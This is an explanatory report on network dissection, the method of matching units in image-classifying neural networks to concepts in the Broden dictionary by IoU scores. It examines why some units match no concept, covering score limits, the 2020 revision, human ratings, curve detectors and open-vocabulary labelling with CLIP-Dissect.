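# Network units that match no concept in a predefined dictionary

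## How network dissection matches units to concepts

Network dissection is a method for naming the internal parts, or units, of a neural network that processes images. Training on examples automatically adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network sorts photographs into the right classes, and nobody decides beforehand what any one unit should respond to. Researchers who look inside afterwards still often find units that respond to something recognisable, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Network Dissection*. They recorded where each unit became active in a large collection of labelled images, then compared those places with the places labelled as each of 1,197 concepts. A unit whose activity lined up well enough with a concept received that concept's name.

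Some units match none of the 1,197 concepts in the dictionary. What these units are depends a good deal on how the procedure defines a match. The original experiments used AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, image classifiers from the 2010s that newer systems have long since surpassed. Some of the networks tested had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Others had learned to classify scenes, such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts, from the Places dataset.

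### Units and activation maps

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters to its input. Each filter covers a small window of the input, multiplies the numbers in the window by its learned weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the window's contents resemble the pattern in the weights, and low elsewhere. The network applies the same filter at every position of the input, and the results form a new grid called the filter's activation map. A unit, also called a channel, is one filter together with its map, and the number at a given position in the map is the unit's activation there.

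The last of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers contains 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions, so one unit produces 196 numbers for each photograph. The input is 224 pixels on a side, so neighbouring positions on the map lie 16 pixels apart in the photograph (own arithmetic). The region of the photograph that can influence a single position, its receptive field, is wider than 16 pixels because every layer below combines information from a neighbourhood. This stacking of layers also explains why Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures among the matches in AlexNet's first two layers, and more objects and parts of objects in its fifth.

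### Broden, the concept dictionary

To compare a unit with human concepts, a researcher needs images in which the concepts are already labelled. Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections (ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset) into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. Broden serves as the method's concept dictionary, a list of human-named concepts with labelled examples that is fixed before anyone examines a network. The concepts fall into six categories.

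| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | generated automatically | 59,250 | pink |

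*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the same work, gives the total as 1,197 classes, but the rows of its table add up to 1,376.

Most labels mark the pixels that belong to the thing they name, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. For the colour labels, a program rather than annotators gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names, following earlier research on how people name colours.

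The five collections did not share a vocabulary, so Bau and colleagues merged their labels until every class corresponded to an English word. They pooled synonyms, except for 29 that they judged too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They kept only concepts with at least ten sample images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Merging therefore makes the dictionary less specific than the original labels, since it has an entry for legs but none for left front legs.

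### Scoring a unit against every concept

Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the trained network without modifying it. For each unit *k* and image *x*, they store the activation map *A<sub>k</sub>(x)*.

The next step is to decide which activations count as high. Units differ in how large their activations get, so each has its own threshold, *T<sub>k</sub>*, set at the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. On a 14 by 14 map, that is about one position per image on average (own arithmetic), though a selective unit will have many such positions in a few images and none in the rest. Because the threshold is relative, every unit has the same share of high positions, however weak or erratic its activity. The procedure therefore scores a unit that does nothing useful like any other.

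The 0.5% threshold is a compromise. Zhou and colleagues tried tighter and looser values on AlexNet. They identified fewer objects with a tighter threshold, while a looser one labelled more and more units as detectors of generic concepts such as colours and textures. They describe two units, one sensitive to paintings and one to horses, that both matched the colour brown best at a loose threshold and could be told apart only at the tight one.

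The activation map is much coarser than the concept labels, which have the image's resolution. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours. The unit "fires" on every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T<sub>k</sub>*, and these pixels form the set *M<sub>k</sub>(x)*. The enlargement is not exact, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting regions may be a few pixels out of place.

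What remains is to compare the unit's pixels with the concept's. Write *L<sub>c</sub>(x)* for the pixels of image *x* that carry the label *c*. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}
$$

The vertical bars count pixels. The numerator is the area where the unit fires and the concept is present, and the denominator is the area where at least one of the two holds. The score ranges from 0, when the unit never fires on the concept, to 1, when it fires on all of the concept's pixels and no others. Firing where the concept is absent lowers the score, as does failing to fire where it is present. Both areas are summed over the whole dataset before the division, so a close match on a few images is not enough for a high score.

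For each concept, Bau and colleagues sum only over images that have at least one label from the concept's category. They exclude the rest because Broden's sources each annotated different things. A close-up from the texture collection, for example, may have no object labels, so if a chair unit fired on it, there would be nothing to check the response against.

Every unit now has 1,197 scores, one per concept. If a unit's highest score exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector of the concept with that score and label it accordingly. A unit that exceeds the cutoff for several concepts is labeled only with the highest-scoring one. The 0.04 cutoff is a convention, and they report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. It is separate from the threshold *T<sub>k</sub>*, which is applied to a unit's activations much earlier in the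 procedure.

### A worked example

Suppose the images relevant to some concept contain 1,000,000 pixels in all. The unit fires on 5,000 of them, which is 0.5%, and the concept covers 20,000. (The numbers are invented, and the calculations are own arithmetic.)

If the two areas share 1,500 pixels, their union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 = 23,500 pixels. The IoU is 1,500 / 23,500, or about 0.064, which is high enough for the unit to count as a detector.

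If the unit's activation mask and the concept's mask share 900 pixels, their union is 24,100 pixels and the IoU is about 0.037. Unless another concept has a high enough IoU, the unit gets no name.

The cutoff between the two outcomes is 962 shared pixels. In the first case, 30% of the unit's firing overlaps the concept, and in the second, 18% does, so the cutoff separates two units that differ in degree.

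Scores are low even for units that look convincing. Of the selected examples on Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection*, a train unit in ResNet-152 has the highest IoU, at 0.293. A dog unit in the same network has 0.216, and a house unit in VGG-16 has 0.070. A unit with a good score may also respond to things its label doesn't cover. A GoogLeNet unit labeled "airplane" has an IoU of 0.144, and Bau and colleagues note that it fires on white ellipsoids as well as on jets.

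Network dissection summarizes a whole layer by counting the distinct concepts among its detectors, since several units often match the same concept. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives these counts only for objects. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places, 81 detected objects, covering 40 different objects. Some of the other 175 units match scenes, parts, materials, textures or colours, so not all of them are unmatched.

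### The 2020 revision

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* and applied it to image-generating networks as well as classifiers. The score is still an IoU with a 4% cutoff, but much of what goes into the score is different.

A segmentation model, a second neural network trained to mark which pixels of an image belong to which concept, replaced Broden's ready-made labels. Because it can label any photograph, it made it possible to test a scene classifier on held-out images of the kind the classifier was built for. But its labels are a less reliable standard of comparison. When a unit responds to different pixels from those the model labels as a chair, the model may be wrong. Its average IoU was 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials.

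The dictionary grew to 1,825 concepts, mainly through a rule that gives every object class four extra part entries, for its top, bottom, left and right halves. The vocabulary is therefore much less rich than its size suggests. The methods section lists 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours (a total of 1,823). The rule accounts for 1,340 of the parts, which leaves only about 112 ordinary ones (own arithmetic). The list includes no scenes or textures, and it has fewer objects than Broden.

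The activation threshold also changed, from the top 0.5% of positions to the top 1%, which makes the unchanged cutoff easier to meet in some cases. In the worked example, the unit would now fire on 10,000 pixels and need to share 1,154 of them with the concept. That is under 12% of its firing area, compared with 19% before (own arithmetic).

With these settings, Bau and colleagues examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels named only places, such as airfields and hangars. Using only a threshold on that unit's peak activation, Bau and colleagues distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

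### Unmatched units

A unit is unmatched if its best IoU with any concept in the dictionary is at or below the cutoff. Whether a unit is matched depends on the dictionary, the images, the activation threshold and the cutoff as much as on the unit itself. The same unit may therefore be unmatched under the 2017 settings and matched under the 2020 settings, or the reverse.

If a unit's best score is 0.02, there are four possible explanations. The unit may be noise, with activity that tracks nothing in particular and contributes nothing to the network's output. It may respond to several concepts, such as cat faces and car fronts, so that the area where it fires overlaps only partly with each. It may respond to a concept that a person looking at the images could name but that Broden, the dictionary, doesn't include, a possibility that Bau and colleagues pointed out. Or it may track a property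 of images that the network reliably uses but people have no concept for.

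## What a score below the cutoff establishes

When a unit is unmatched, its firing overlaps no concept in the dictionary by more than the cutoff. Network dissection does not measure whether a person could describe what the unit responds to, or whether the unit has a function in the network.

Whether people can describe a unit does not depend on what the dictionary contains. If Bau and colleagues had left airplanes out of their 2020 dictionary, unit 150 of the scene classifier might well have gone unmatched, but a person looking at the images that activated it most strongly would still have seen airplanes.

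Neither a low nor a high IoU score establishes a unit's function in the network. The score depends only on the unit's activations and the labels, not on anything later in the network. If someone set every weight that carries the unit's output to the next layer to zero, its IoU with every concept would stay the same. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions. IoU bears only on the first condition.

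A unit whose overlap score falls below the cutoff can still track a concept in the dictionary.

### Concepts too common or too rare to match

Each unit fires on a fixed share of positions, 0.5% in the 2017 version of the method. Call this share *q*, and let *p* be the share of pixels that the concept covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger, so

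$$
\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(q,\,p)}{\max(q,\,p)}
$$

If a concept covers a share *p* of pixels, the ceiling is 0.005/*p* when *p* is above 0.5%, and it falls to the cutoff of 0.04 when *p* reaches 12.5%. For rarer concepts the ceiling is *p*/0.005, which falls to the cutoff at 0.02%. No unit can therefore match a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of pixels, however closely it tracks the concept. The table gives some values between these limits, along with the share of the unit's firing that must fall on the concept for a match. All these figures were calculated for this report.

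| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's firing needed on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | no match possible |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | no match possible |

Colours are near the upper limit on how many pixels a concept can cover and still be matched. Broden has eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of pixels on average, and the highest possible score for a colour with that coverage is 0.055. To match it, a unit would need about 74% of its firing to be on that colour. If black covers more than 12.5% of Broden's pixels, a unit that fires only on black cannot be labelled "black" (own arithmetic).

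Concepts with few examples are at the other end. The lower limit of 0.02% amounts to one full image in 5,000. An object that fills a tenth of each of ten images, the fewest Broden allows, covers the area of one full image, so it could not reach the cutoff in any category with more than 5,000 labelled images. The object category is larger than that. ADE, which supplies many of the object labels, has some 17,800 images even counting only those with scene labels (calculated here from the class counts).

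The same low score can therefore describe very different units. A unit scores 0.03 if all of its firing falls on a concept that covers 16.7% of pixels. It also scores 0.03 if it fires on every pixel of a concept that covers 0.015% of pixels, with 97% of its firing falling elsewhere (own arithmetic). Most people would call only the first a detector. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) re-examines units that had passed the cutoff and defines two separate measures that would tell these cases apart: the proportion of a class's items that drive the unit above a threshold, and the proportion of all other items that do.

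These limits need a correction for the 2017 method, which sets a unit's threshold over all images but sums the IoU only over images labelled for the concept's category. Within those images, the unit may fire on much more or much less than 0.5% of pixels. Broden's 47 texture classes, with about 140 images each, make up some 6,600 of its roughly 60,000 images, or 11%. A unit that fired only on those images would fire on about 4.6% of their pixels, and no texture would be too common for it to match. A unit that fires mostly on streets and rooms might fire on only 0.1% of the texture pixels. An average texture covers 2.1% of those pixels, so the unit's IoU with it could be at most 0.047, and the unit would pass only if nearly all of that firing fell on the right texture (own arithmetic).

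In 2020 Bau and colleagues scored every concept on the same held-out images, so no such correction applies. With the threshold set at the top 1% of positions, the limits become 25% and 0.04% by my calculation.

### Labels that cover the whole image

Scene labels create another difficulty because they cover every pixel of an image, while a unit in a convolutional layer responds to particular places in it. Suppose a unit fires on a stove at one position in each photograph of a kitchen. The label "kitchen" covers all 196 positions of the map, so the other 195 count as misses. The unit's IoU with "kitchen" cannot exceed 1/196, or about 0.005, even if the network could recognise every kitchen from that one position. The unit could match the label only if it fired on at least eight positions per kitchen on average (own arithmetic, ignoring the effects of enlarging the map).

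Broden also labels textures by whole image, but the mismatch is probably milder for them. A close-up of something striped has stripes nearly everywhere, so a unit sensitive to stripes can fire across much of the image. Few scenes have a pattern that fills the photograph like this.

### How far the cutoff is above chance

A cutoff of 0.04 sounds very low, but two unrelated sets of pixels overlap even less. If the unit's firing is independent of the concept, the two share *qp* of all pixels, and the expected score is approximately

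$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{qp}{q + p - qp}
$$

The score expected by chance rises with *p*, the share of pixels the concept covers, and reaches its maximum, the unit's firing share *q*, only when the concept covers every pixel. If a unit fires on 0.5% of pixels, the chance score never exceeds 0.005, so the cutoff is at least eight times the chance score. The cutoff is 12 times the chance score for a concept that covers 1% of pixels and 48 times for one that covers 0.1%. Under the 2020 settings, the maximum chance score is 0.01, so the cutoff is at least four times the chance score (own arithmetic).

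An unmatched unit whose best score is 0.03 still scores at least six times the 2017 chance level. The cutoff it missed is a convention, so missing it does not show that the unit is unrelated to the concept.

A unit's best score can exceed the level expected under independence by chance, because network dissection tries 1,197 concepts on each unit and keeps the best. A unit fires at about 58,800 positions across Broden (own arithmetic), and accidental overlaps would average out if these were independent draws. But neighbouring positions cover largely the same part of the photograph, and labels come in connected regions, so a unit and a concept tend to coincide over a whole patch or not at all. The effective number of independent comparisons is therefore closer to the number of objects or images, which is small for some concepts. The average scene class has only 38 images. With so few, a handful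 of chance overlaps can raise a score considerably, and the best of 1,197 scores will often be one that benefited from them.

Because concepts also occur together, a unit that responds to some general property of outdoor photographs will overlap with sky, grass, trees and roads more than an independent unit would, without tracking any of them in particular. Restricting the sum to one category can strengthen this effect. A unit that fires only on texture images, with no preference among textures, has a chance score of about 0.015 for an average texture, three times the supposed maximum. It would get a label if only 5.6% of its firing landed on a single texture, and an even spread would already put 2.1% there (own arithmetic).

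The eight-to-one ratio therefore overstates how hard it is to reach the cutoff by chance. A better baseline would keep the same images and smooth maps but remove whatever is special about individual units, as random rotation does.

### How many units go unmatched

Published results mostly count distinct concepts, so it is hard to tell from them how many units are unmatched. In the last convolutional layer of the 2020 scene classifier, the 512 units matched 93 distinct concepts, which means that at most 419 units were unmatched (own arithmetic). The actual number is lower because some units in that layer share a label, such as "airplane" or "head".

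Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and, after training, found more detectors and more distinct concepts. When they went on to 1,024 and 2,048 units, the number of distinct concepts did not rise significantly. Most of the additional units must have matched a concept that another unit already matched, or matched none, and it is impossible to tell from a count of distinct concepts how many did each.

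Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, provide a way to narrow the range. They reproduced network dissection as a baseline for their own method and applied it to two versions of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, one from the TorchVision software library and one from network dissection's own collection. They counted the distinct concepts among the units' best matches twice, once with no cutoff and once with the cutoff of 0.04. In the last convolutional layer they found:

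| Category | TorchVision, no cutoff | TorchVision, above 0.04 | Network dissection's version, no cutoff | Network dissection's version, above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 47 | 31 | 52 | 38 |
| Part | 27 | 24 | 25 | 20 |
| Scene | 31 | 11 | 24 | 10 |
| Material | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Texture | 29 | 24 | 33 | 28 |
| Colour | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 144 | 96 | 144 | 102 |

In the TorchVision network, the cutoff removes 48 concepts. Each was the best match of at least one unit, and all of its units scored too low, so at least 48 units are unmatched. Each of the 96 remaining concepts matches at least one unit, so at most 416 units are unmatched. The range for the other version is 42 to 410. In an earlier layer of the TorchVision network, the tenth of thirteen, the cutoff reduces the number of distinct concepts from 114 to 51, so between 63 and 461 units are unmatched (own arithmetic).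 The share of unmatched units in these layers could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to well over three quarters.

The TorchVision network loses about two thirds of its scene labels and a sixth of its texture labels, even though both kinds of label cover whole images. This difference is consistent with the limits on the score. Some of the units that lost a scene label may be local units that help to identify the scene, or they may have little to do with it, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

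The scoring formula adds some uncertainty because Chormai and colleagues write it as a sum over images that contain the concept, whereas the original sums over all images labelled for the concept's category. Taken literally, their version would ignore a unit's firing on images without the concept, which would raise the scores. However, they report that their results for network dissection's version of VGG-16 resemble the published ones.

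### Freiesleben's criticism of the cutoff

Freiesleben thinks that network dissection sets its standard far too low. He points out that Bau and colleagues do not explain their cutoff of 0.04, and that even their best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. He finds that only a small fraction of units exceed the cutoff even in ResNet, the network with the most distinct matches. About a quarter of the dictionary's concepts match at least one ResNet unit, while as many as 37 units share the label "airplane". He concludes that the evidence for human concepts in individual units is very weak.

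Part of this criticism misreads IoU. Freiesleben takes a score of 30% to mean that the unit and the concept match only to that extent, but a unit that fires exclusively on a concept covering 2% of pixels cannot score above 0.25. Low scores are partly a result of letting every unit fire on the same small area. His figure for the dictionary also implies, by my arithmetic, that about 300 distinct concepts have a matching unit in ResNet, so at least that many units pass, and more if labels repeat as often as he says.

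The case against a single cutoff is strong, because it sets different standards of evidence for concepts of different sizes. If a concept covers 0.5% of pixels, a unit can pass with less than 8% of its firing on the concept, and it takes the concept's name even though the other 92% falls elsewhere. If a concept covers 10% of pixels, a unit needs 81% of its firing on the concept to pass.

The original work, published six years before Freiesleben's criticism, reports that other cutoffs leave the networks in the same order. Zhou and colleagues give this order as ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, from the most distinct concepts to the fewest. This is a good answer to the criticism when comparing which architecture has more nameable units, but it does not help with an individual unit. A unit that scores 0.035 has a name at a cutoff of 0.03 and none at 0.04.

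A stricter cutoff would not make the unmatched group easier to interpret either. At a cutoff of 0.1, the group would include the scene classifier's airplane unit, which has an IoU of 0.09, even though that unit's peak activation is a good guide to whether a photograph shows an airplane. Accepting Freiesleben's criticism would leave more unmatched units to explain, including some like the airplane unit.

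### Sanity checks on the metric

Even if the cutoff is arbitrary, IoU can still distinguish the right description of a unit from one that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests IoU and 17 other metrics that researchers use, or could use, to judge whether a description fits a unit. In a simple example from the paper, a unit fires on images of two dogs and a cat but not on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right description is "pet". A metric that measures only how many of the firing images fit the description gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". A metric that measures only how many of the images fitting the description make the unit fire also gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat". IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

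Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the missing labels test, they started from the best or known description of a unit and randomly deleted half of that concept's positive labels, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random positive labels until the concept was twice as large. A sound metric should give the damaged version a lower score in both tests. They required a drop of at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

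Only five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU fell for 93.6% of real units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra ones. Accuracy fell for only 23.8% and 70.4%, because most units fire rarely and the score is dominated by the many inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. IoU ignores these inputs, which matters for a method that has every unit fire on 0.5% of positions. Human raters usually see only the images that activate a unit most strongly, and the metric closest to this check failed the extra labels test on every unit.

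This is good evidence that IoU can rank a correct description above a damaged one. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary for a reliable metric, but not sufficient. This limitation matters considerably for unmatched units, because the tests start from a description that fits, and an unmatched unit may have none among the candidates. In that case, even a metric that ranks the candidates correctly can only identify the best of several poor descriptions. The tests also measure changes in the score without using a cutoff, so they give no reason to set one at 0.04 or any other value. The vision experiments used ImageNet, Places365 and CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, rather than Broden, whose categories are uneven.

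Before computing the IoU, network dissection reduces each activation to firing or not firing. In the same paper, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this discards useful information and that no single threshold suits all units. They took units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, IoU averaged 0.81 and correlation, which uses the full range of activations, averaged 0.88. IoU had the advantage of a threshold tuned on a small sample of units in each setting, whereas network dissection always uses the top 0.5% of activations. Some units may therefore be unmatched because they track a listed concept at moderate levels of activation, which the threshold removes before the comparison with the dictionary.

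## Concepts missing from the dictionary

Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit would score badly if it matched "a human-understandable concept that is absent in Broden". They planned to add more kinds of concept to later versions of Broden.

This explanation holds only if people who look at the images that activate the unit can agree on a description and no dictionary entry means the same thing. If it is correct, labelling the missing concept throughout Broden's images should raise the unit's best IoU above the cutoff, unless the concept is too common or too rare to match.

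The final layer of a classifier shows that such gaps exist, because training ties each of its units to one class, which fixes the unit's meaning. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) examined a ResNet-18 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. Broden includes the names of 267 of these classes. The other 98, or 27% (own arithmetic), have ordinary English names that Broden lacks, though it may include near-synonyms for a few. Units in earlier layers have no assigned class, so researchers have to ask what people see in them.

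### Human descriptions of AlexNet's units

Bau and colleagues did this for an AlexNet trained on Places, with raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The descriptions came from an earlier study in which three people looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, wrote a short phrase and said how confident they were. Zhou and colleagues explain that they kept the most common phrase or, where the three disagreed, the one with the highest confidence. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters then judged its phrase valid.

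In the next round, raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether a person had written the phrase or it was one of network dissection's labels.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with an agreed description | Approval of human-written descriptions | Approval of network dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
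| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The approval figures cover only the units with an agreed description. Even among these, network dissection's labels had lower approval than the human labels in every layer, by 20 percentage points in the last layer and 45 in the first. People could therefore describe many units that network dissection described badly.

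Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to the dictionary, which had enough colours and textures to label only a minority of the units there well. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by type of concept partly fits this explanation. In the last layer, raters approved 96% of the human descriptions of texture units but only 39% of network dissection's. For scene units, network dissection did slightly better than people, with 86% against 81%. Broden lists far more scenes than textures, so the labels are worse where the list is shorter. But the scoring rule also makes colours hard to match, which may account for some of the poor labels in the first layer, and the two causes can't be separated using the raters' votes.

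More basically, a poor label does not mean that a unit is unmatched, and the published ratings do not separate labels above the cutoff from those below it. If the dictionary lacks the right concept but has a related one that overlaps the unit well enough, the unit passes with the wrong name. Gaps in the dictionary therefore produce mislabelled units as well as unmatched ones, and the ratings do not give the proportion of each. The comparison also favours the human descriptions, since each had passed one round of approval before the vote.

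A label can be poor without being plainly wrong. For example, network dissection labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while the human description was "horizontal lines". A crosswalk is a set of parallel stripes, so both phrases may fit the same patches. But if the human description is right, the unit should also fire on window blinds and the slats of a bench. If the dictionary lists crosswalks but not horizontal lines, network dissection can only assign the narrower label.

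### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

Images with horizontal lines and no crosswalk would help decide between the two descriptions. Researchers have done this kind of test thoroughly for some early units of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and published the results in Circuits, a series of articles in the online journal Distill.

*Curve detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied ten units in one layer that respond to curved lines. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, largely regardless of their colour, brightness and texture. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of them, unit 379, show clocks. Someone labelling the unit from a dictionary that included clocks but not curves could easily have called it a clock detector.

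Several tests support the broader description. In feature visualization, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a unit fire as strongly as possible. The program produced curves every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues rewarded it for producing varied images. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The groups separated clearly by activation. The team also drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings activated the unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did, so the unit can fire without a clock.

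The description fits less well when the unit fires weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its expected activation, a measure that weights each level of activation by how often it occurs. Some of the remainder came from labelling errors, because many images labelled as having no curve contained faint curves.

Network dissection would probably not find a good label for such a unit. Broden has no category for lines or shapes, and its merged labels do not specify orientation. The method could only describe the unit by the objects or textures that contain curves, each of which would cover a small part of its firing.

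Fifteen units in the preceding layer respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred pattern on the other. The researchers had not expected this, whereas curves are an obvious thing to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives examples such as the latticework of a microphone against an out-of-focus background. The units fire where the amount of detail changes within a single object as well as at boundaries between objects, so "boundary detectors" would not fully describe them. Artificial images confirmed the description, as they had for the curve units. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations of the pattern, and together the units covered the full circle.

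The network's weights provide separate evidence. The fifteen units get their strongest inputs from two groups of earlier units, one responding to fine detail and the other to its absence, and each detector combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement. In the next layer, eight of the 20 units with the strongest connections from these detectors help to find boundaries. Similar detectors occur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and possibly in an AlexNet trained on Places, the kind of network whose units the raters described.

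Both families of units became easy to recognise once someone had described the pattern. Photographers already have a word, *bokeh*, for the look of an out-of-focus background. These units therefore differ from cases where people would first have to learn a new concept.

Early units can also be hard to describe for reasons other than a missing name. Gorton (2024) re-examined InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large learned set. At least some units that researchers had been unable to interpret contributed to interpretable features. Adding concepts to the predefined dictionary would not help with such a unit if the feature can only be read from several units together.

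### Labelling with an open vocabulary

Circuits researchers spent a great deal of time on each family of units. Open-vocabulary methods try to avoid both this manual work and the limits of a fixed dictionary. One such method, Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar vectors for images and text that belong together.

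1. Run a set of probing images and a list of candidate words through CLIP. For each image *i* and word *j*, take the inner product of their vectors, *P<sub>ij</sub>* = *I<sub>i</sub>* · *T<sub>j</sub>*, which is high when the word suits the image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study. For each unit *k*, average the activation map to get one number per image, and collect these numbers in a list *q<sub>k</sub>*.
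3. Compare *q<sub>k</sub>* with every word's column in the table *P*, and label the unit with the word whose column is most similar.

Much depends on how the last step measures similarity. Oikarinen and Weng got poor results from cosine similarity, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Their best measure is a refinement of this score:

$$
\mathrm{score}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)
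$$

Here *B<sub>k</sub>* is the set of images that activate unit *k* most strongly. The first term is high if the word *t* suits all of these images. The second term lowers the score of words, such as "picture", that suit the top images of many units. The number λ sets the size of this penalty.

Network dissection defines each concept only by labelled pixels, so adding a concept means labelling more images. In CLIP-Dissect, adding a concept means adding a line to a text file. The usual list, the 20,000 most common English words, is much longer than network dissection's but still fixed.

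Oikarinen and Weng tested how the choice of concept list affects the labels given to units in the final layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct labels are the ImageNet class names. They kept the images the same and measured how close the chosen labels were in meaning to the class names, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.42 with 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000 common words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. A larger list helped only when it contained better words for these units.

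They also compared the two methods on the same dictionary, using the 267 Places classes that Broden includes. Network dissection labeled 44% of the units correctly and CLIP-Dissect 58%. Network dissection therefore mislabeled more than half of the units even though the right concept was in its dictionary, so a bad label does not always mean that the dictionary lacks the concept. Most or all of these classes are scenes, whose whole-image labels are hard for network dissection to match.

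A concept can also be missing from the images rather than the list. Oikarinen and Weng tested this with probing images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the right breed to 46 of the 118 dog units in the final layer and the right species to 22 of the 59 bird units. In one case it identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Guessing at random among the 118 breeds would label about one of the 118 dog units correctly (own arithmetic). The method can work without the concept because a heron unit responds a little to things that look somewhat like herons, and CLIP rates the same pictures as somewhat heron-like. An IoU with herons would be zero here because the images contain no heron pixels.

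CLIP-Dissect averages each unit's activation map, which discards the position of the response. This loss matters most for simple patterns. The method labelled one early unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when "blue" was probably the better label. It missed that a third unit responds to white backgrounds. These mistakes are the same sort as "crosswalk", and a longer list of concepts does not prevent them.

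### What remains unexplained

When Oikarinen and Weng allowed any of the 20,000 words, they counted 70% of the units in their ResNet-18 and 78% in their ResNet-50 as interpretable. They conclude that 20% to 30% of units have no simple explanation.

That share depends on another cutoff, however. Two evaluators compared the labels of 500 units with each unit's ten most activating images, scoring a good match 1, a partial match 0.5 and a poor match 0. Oikarinen and Weng set the cutoff at the lowest similarity score for which the labels of units above it averaged at least 0.75. The labels of units below it still averaged 0.53, so many supposedly uninterpretable units had labels that were at least partly right. But matching ten images is a fairly easy test. When Oikarinen and Weng looked at a wider range of activations, images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label.

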